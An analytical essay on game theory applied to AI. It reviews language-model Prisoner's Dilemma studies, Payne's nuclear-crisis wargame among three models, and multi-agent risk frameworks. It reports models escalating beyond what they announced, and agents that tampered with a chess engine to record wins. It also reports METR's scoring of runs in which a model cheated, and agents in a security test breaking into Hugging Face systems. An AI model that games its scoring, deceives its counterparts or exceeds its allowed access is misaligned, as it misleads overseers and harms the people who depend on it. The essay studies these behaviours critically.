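Schelling's ABC experiment had shown that the names of the options affect people's choices, although names make no difference in von Neumann's theory. Whether names affect choices is a more pressing question for language models, because they receive only words.

Akata and colleagues therefore changed the letters, the order of the options and the unit of payment, and they tried two cover stories, one of them a cooking competition. GPT-4 still rarely cooperated again after a single defection. The rate of joint cooperation stayed at or below 10 per cent in all but two combinations of letters and units. Both exceptions paid in coins, though there is no obvious reason why coins should make a player more forgiving than dollars.

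Information about the partner had a much larger effect. When the experimenters told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started to cooperate again. When they told it that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, including the first. A game theorist can accept both results, since a remark about mistakes is evidence about the opponent. But a cooperation rate measured with one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate with another.

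The neutral letters were also meant to keep a model that has read thousands of pages about the Prisoner's Dilemma from repeating what it has read, as it might if it recognised the words "cooperate" and "defect". Calling the options J and F removes those words, but the four pairs of payoffs are still in their familiar order, which a model may also recognise. If it does, the experiment measures its memory of the literature on the game rather than how it would act in a new situation with the same structure.

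One way around this is to use games with no published results. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce the average behaviour of human players in earlier experiments, though the models could in principle have learned those averages from published papers. More usefully, the study also registered predictions for versions of the games outside the range that people had played. If human subjects later match these predictions, the models can't have been recalling published results. Even then, only the averages would match, and Dresher and Flood's experiment was interesting largely because of what two particular men wrote in their logs.

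### A ladder with thirty rungs

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used a much longer list of options. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

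Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital. Payne adapted them from the "escalation ladder" of RAND's Herman Kahn.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one.

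Because each announcement and each action had a place on the ladder, Payne could measure deception. With free text, someone would have had to judge whether a vague promise counted as broken. On the lower rungs, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. On the middle rungs, where the nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

The models' success depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

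| Wins | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude against Gemini | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| Claude against GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 |
| Gemini against GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 |

GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. This seems right, even from so few games. But the deadline may not have caused the difference, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one of them, the briefing tells each leader that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear strike and adds, "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate the deadline from the story.

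The other briefings also encourage action, warning that the leader will lose his allies or face challenges around the world if he backs down. In one game, Claude's private notes cite "this opportunity may not come again" as a reason to press on. Payne replies to such criticism that all three models read the same briefings and behaved very differently. The wording therefore did not determine everything, but he would have to run the same crises with calmer briefings to find out how much it contributed.

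### What the scoring rewarded

Payne finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming that the models never made a concession. He suggests that training may have taught them to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation may lie in his rules.

After each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' values on the ladder. Suppose one state launches a full-scale conventional assault, which has a value of 80. If the other returns to its starting position, with a value of 0, the gap is 80. If it stops fighting and proposes a ceasefire, with a value of −15, the gap is 95. A concession therefore always does worse than returning to the starting position, and a state that falls far enough behind loses the game.

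Under another rule, a threat to destroy the enemy's cities has a value of 850 but counts as only 350 until either side has used a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne introduced the rule so that moving from nuclear threats to nuclear use would remain a significant step. But the rule also rewards players for taking that step by giving their threats full value. This incentive may partly explain the 95 per cent figure.

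This can't be the whole explanation. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers, though they could watch the territory change from turn to turn. GPT-5.2 also held back in the open-ended games and lost all four of its games against the other models, which a player guided only by the score would not have done.

The rules also don't allow a negotiated settlement. A game ends when one side wins enough territory, one side surrenders, both launch everything, or time runs out. The two leaders in Payne's game can write each other public statements, but no statement can end the crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, ended the Cuban missile crisis with a partly secret bargain in which both withdrew missiles. Territory in the game is also zero-sum, although Dalkey pointed out that nuclear war is not.

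No people played under these rules either, and officers or students might have escalated too. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the experimenters framed the scenario. A newer test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation, so its scenarios at least include subjects on which rivals can both gain by agreeing.

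Payne also takes the models' references to credibility, rungs and windows of opportunity as support for Kahn and Schelling. This is weak evidence, because the models were almost certainly trained on text about both men's ideas, and the prompts use the terms "escalation control" and "action rung". It shows that the models can apply the theory, but not that the theory is true of states.

### Winning at chess without playing better chess

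In both experiments, the software ignored any answer that was not on the menu. An agent that can run commands on a computer is not limited in this way. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language-model agents to win against a much stronger chess engine. The agents could make moves and also run commands on the computer hosting the game.

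*When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats, Study Finds*, a February 2025 *Time* report, states that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 per cent of its runs and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 per cent of its runs. Older models such as GPT-4o tried only after the researchers hinted that normal play would not work.

AI researchers use the term *specification gaming* for meeting the stated measure of success in a way its designers did not intend. Whether the term applies here depends on what "win" means. Someone who asks for a win at chess normally means a win by the rules, without having to say so. The researchers had deliberately left the opportunity open to see which agents would take it. The rates therefore measure how often agents used an option the researchers already knew about, under one set of instructions,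 and may differ for an option nobody had foreseen.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern would have said, correctly, that a player who alters the board is no longer playing chess, but the computer carried on and recorded a win. The game on the computer had a larger strategy set than chess, since it included every command the machine would carry out, and its payoff depended on the recorded result. The designers had analysed chess, but the agent was playing this larger game. No theorem failed, just as none failed when the row player met a third column. The fixed-rules assumption failed, or more exactly the belief that the designers' list of strategies was complete.

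Wiener wanted the rules built into a chess machine as constraints, and for Libratus or a Go program the surrounding software enforces them well. For an agent that writes and runs software, the constraints would have to block harmful commands and permit useful ones, but the same command can be harmful or useful.

The problem also affects attempts to measure what agents can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by the hours a skilled person would need and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

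The largest estimate is more than 23 times the smallest, although the model and its behaviour are the same in both. A payoff table has an entry for every combination of strategies, but these tasks came with scores only for solving and failing, so somebody had to decide afterwards how to value a run in which the model got the score without doing the task. A company that wants finished work should probably use a low figure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions may learn more from the runs counted as failures under that low figure.

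In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

### Lists that nobody has to write

In one sense the agent's options are as fixed as a chess player's. If a command may contain up to 1,000 characters and there are 100 different characters, there are roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible commands. Because this number is finite, the game in which players choose among these commands has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The designers could say that they had listed every option, but they don't know what nearly all of them do.

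Harsanyi's method would turn this into uncertainty about payoffs, but a designer can't assign a sensible probability to each of 10²⁰⁰⁰ commands he has never looked at. Halpern and Rêgo's virtual move fits his situation better, since it lets him allow for "something I have not thought of". Other theorists have looked for ways to analyse a game without listing its moves or payoffs.

One method estimates a game's payoffs from simulations, so nobody has to know them in advance. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2025) survey this approach in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. The analyst picks a few strategies, which may be complete programs, lets them play each other many times, enters the average results in a payoff table, and solves the table like any other.

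If the averages are close to the true payoffs, an equilibrium of the estimated table is an approximate equilibrium of the true one. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true payoff. In an equilibrium of the estimated table, no player appears to gain by changing strategy. A player's present payoff may be ε lower than its estimate and the alternative ε higher, so the true gain from changing is at most 2ε. With 100 simulated games per entry, an estimated chance of winning has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

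Payne's results are a rough example. Two governments might each choose one of his three models to advise them in a crisis. Without a deadline, both should choose Claude, which won all its games against the other two, and with one, both should choose GPT-5.2. But each entry in that table rests on one to five games, and GPT-5.2 beat Gemini only 3–2, so a few more games might change the advice.

The guarantee of 2ε also covers only the strategies in the table. A government that found a fourth model, or a better way of instructing one of the three, could gain much more than 2ε. The analyst can relax the requirement that the strategy set be complete by training new programs against the current solution and adding them to the table, as in the self-play methods. He still needs control of the simulator. If an agent can tamper with it, as in the chess experiment, the game being played may no longer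 follow the simulator's rules.

Another approach treats text itself as a strategy. In *States as Strings as Strategies*, Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2024) study conversations such as arranging a meeting or trading fruit. Each of a player's options is an instruction to a language model about how to write the player's message, for example in a friendly or an aggressive tone. The model writes the messages, and standard methods from game theory then find a good mixture of instructions. The model can also generate new instructions to add to the player's options.

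This gives players many more strategies than the few fixed bids that Nash and his colleagues allowed in 1952. But the payoffs are less certain, because a language model also judges how well a conversation went for each side, and a player might score well by writing messages that mislead the judge.

Programs have an advantage over ordinary players because they can read each other. Moshe Tennenholtz used this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), before language models could write the programs. Suppose each of Tucker's two prisoners submits a program that chooses for him, and each program can inspect the other's text before it decides. Suppose also that both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep silent. Otherwise confess." Both then serve three years. If either switches to a different program, the other's program confesses, and the prisoner who switched serves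 at least five. Neither gains by switching, so mutual silence is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

Each program actually reads the other, which was missing from Howard's metagame. The change is in the players' information, and the new equilibrium depends on a guarantee that the program a player shows is the one that will run. The test for identical text is very strict. If the programs differed by one extra space, both men would go to prison for five years.

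*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives up more of the theory to cover more cases. It distinguishes *miscoordination*, when agents with compatible goals fail to act together, from *conflict*, when their goals differ, and *collusion*, when agents cooperate although people want them to compete. GPT-4's failure to take turns is a small example of miscoordination. Three telephone companies whose bidding programs all settled on 30 cents would be colluding.

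The report by Hammond and colleagues also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including differences in information, difficulty making credible commitments, and pressures that favour some kinds of agent over others. Another is that a group of agents may act like a single agent with abilities or goals that none of its members has. This relaxes the assumption that the list of players is fixed, a part of the fixed-rules assumption that the other approaches keep, since a thousand agents modelled separately may behave as one player.

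The framework gives a designer a list of things to look for, but it has no game value or equilibrium to solve for, and two people could apply it to the same system and reach different conclusions. A designer who cannot identify the players may still find the checklist more useful than an exact solution to a game that does not match the system.

### Is AI built as a strategic actor?

Amadae, who traced the Cold War's idea of rationality to military command, thinks that idea still influences AI. She writes that this theory of intelligence "in principle leaves no distinction between human beings and artificial intelligences". In an interview summarised in the Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, she says that AI "is programmed to be a strategic rational actor". People also believe that countries and companies have to race to build it. In her view, the systems compete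 because their builders do, and their competition then seems to confirm that everyone has to compete.

This resembles Bateson's spiral of suspicious diplomats, except that the theory is now built into a machine. The theory describes some systems well, such as Libratus, which computed an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game. It would be hard to find a more purely strategic actor.

It describes language models less well. Their builders first train them to continue text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Nobody gives GPT-4 a payoff table and a method for finding equilibria. Akata and colleagues suspect that it cannot reason back from the end of a game because it was trained to predict the next word. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model because it held back. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made it reluctant to escalate, though he cannot prove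 this from outside OpenAI. He also describes an earlier tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and OpenAI's remained cooperative even when exploited. If both companies had programmed the same strategic actor, their models should have behaved more alike.

The agents that tampered with a chess game pursued a win without regard to the accepted rules, but this does not necessarily support Amadae's claim, because a program can pursue a score without reasoning about an opponent at all, as programs in most research on reinforcement learning do. A fair version of her claim would be that some training methods produce systems that pursue a measured goal too literally, which Wiener also feared.

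The Cold War may also have influenced these models through their training text. Payne notes that this text includes strategic writing from that period in which tactical nuclear weapons are ordinary, usable weapons. A model trained on it might treat them the same way without anyone having programmed it to. He offers this as one of several possible explanations. To test it, researchers would have to train similar models with and without that literature, which is expensive, and compare them in the same crises.

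### Cooperation and origins

Since Nash, game theory has covered more than zero-sum games, in which one person's gain is another's loss. It also gives conditions under which selfish players will cooperate, for instance if another round is likely enough or if each can read the other's program. The Center for Humane Technology attributes to Amadae the view that game theory reduces everything valuable to a zero-sum contest, but that is true only of the zero-sum games within the theory.

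Her own remedy can be written as a game. She advises people to ask themselves whether they would cooperate if the other person had already done so. Someone who answers yes has different payoffs from Tucker's prisoners. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither player gains by defecting if the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and a player who doubts the other may still defect, which is why she puts so much weight on trust.

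Amadae could answer that her complaint is about how people use the theory. She says that her students in Finland cooperate when she shows them the Prisoner's Dilemma, and she thinks it is almost a crime to teach it to them. If teaching the dilemma makes people less cooperative, it is no defence that another chapter of the textbook explains cooperation. But this argument repeats Bateson's claim about the theory's users and needs the same kind of evidence. Her account of her students is an anecdote, and their behaviour is not unusual, since the two men at RAND mostly cooperated too.

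It is also a mistake to judge an idea by its origin. The minimax theorem would be just as true if the military had commissioned it, and low-regret methods protect a player equally well in a card game and in an air battle. Origins can still explain which problems received attention and which assumptions later researchers adopted without much thought. Finding such assumptions in AI research requires separating them from choices that any engineer would have made.

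The fixed menu exists mostly for practical reasons. A program that trains or tests an agent automatically needs a list of the actions it may accept and a rule for scoring the result. An engineer who had never heard of von Neumann would still write down both. Shannon chose chess for much the same reason, as do the people who now test language models on chess and two-option games. These games are inherited, but researchers choose them deliberately, and the choice is useful. Akata and colleagues add that researchers understand the games well, so the results are easy to interpret and to compare with what people do.

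Payne took his escalation ladder from Kahn, his states from the Cold War and his scoring from a contest over territory. He also chose to give the models 21 ways to escalate and none to end the crisis by agreement, though a treaty would have been no harder to program than an accident. He made these choices openly, because he wanted to test ideas from that period. Someone who reads only that the models never backed down could easily miss them.

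Payne has published his code, so other researchers could find out how much the menu matters. They could add a settlement that both leaders have to accept, give each side something to gain from it, and run the 21 games again with the same three models. If the models then settled, researchers could attribute the missing concessions more to Kahn's ladder than to language models.
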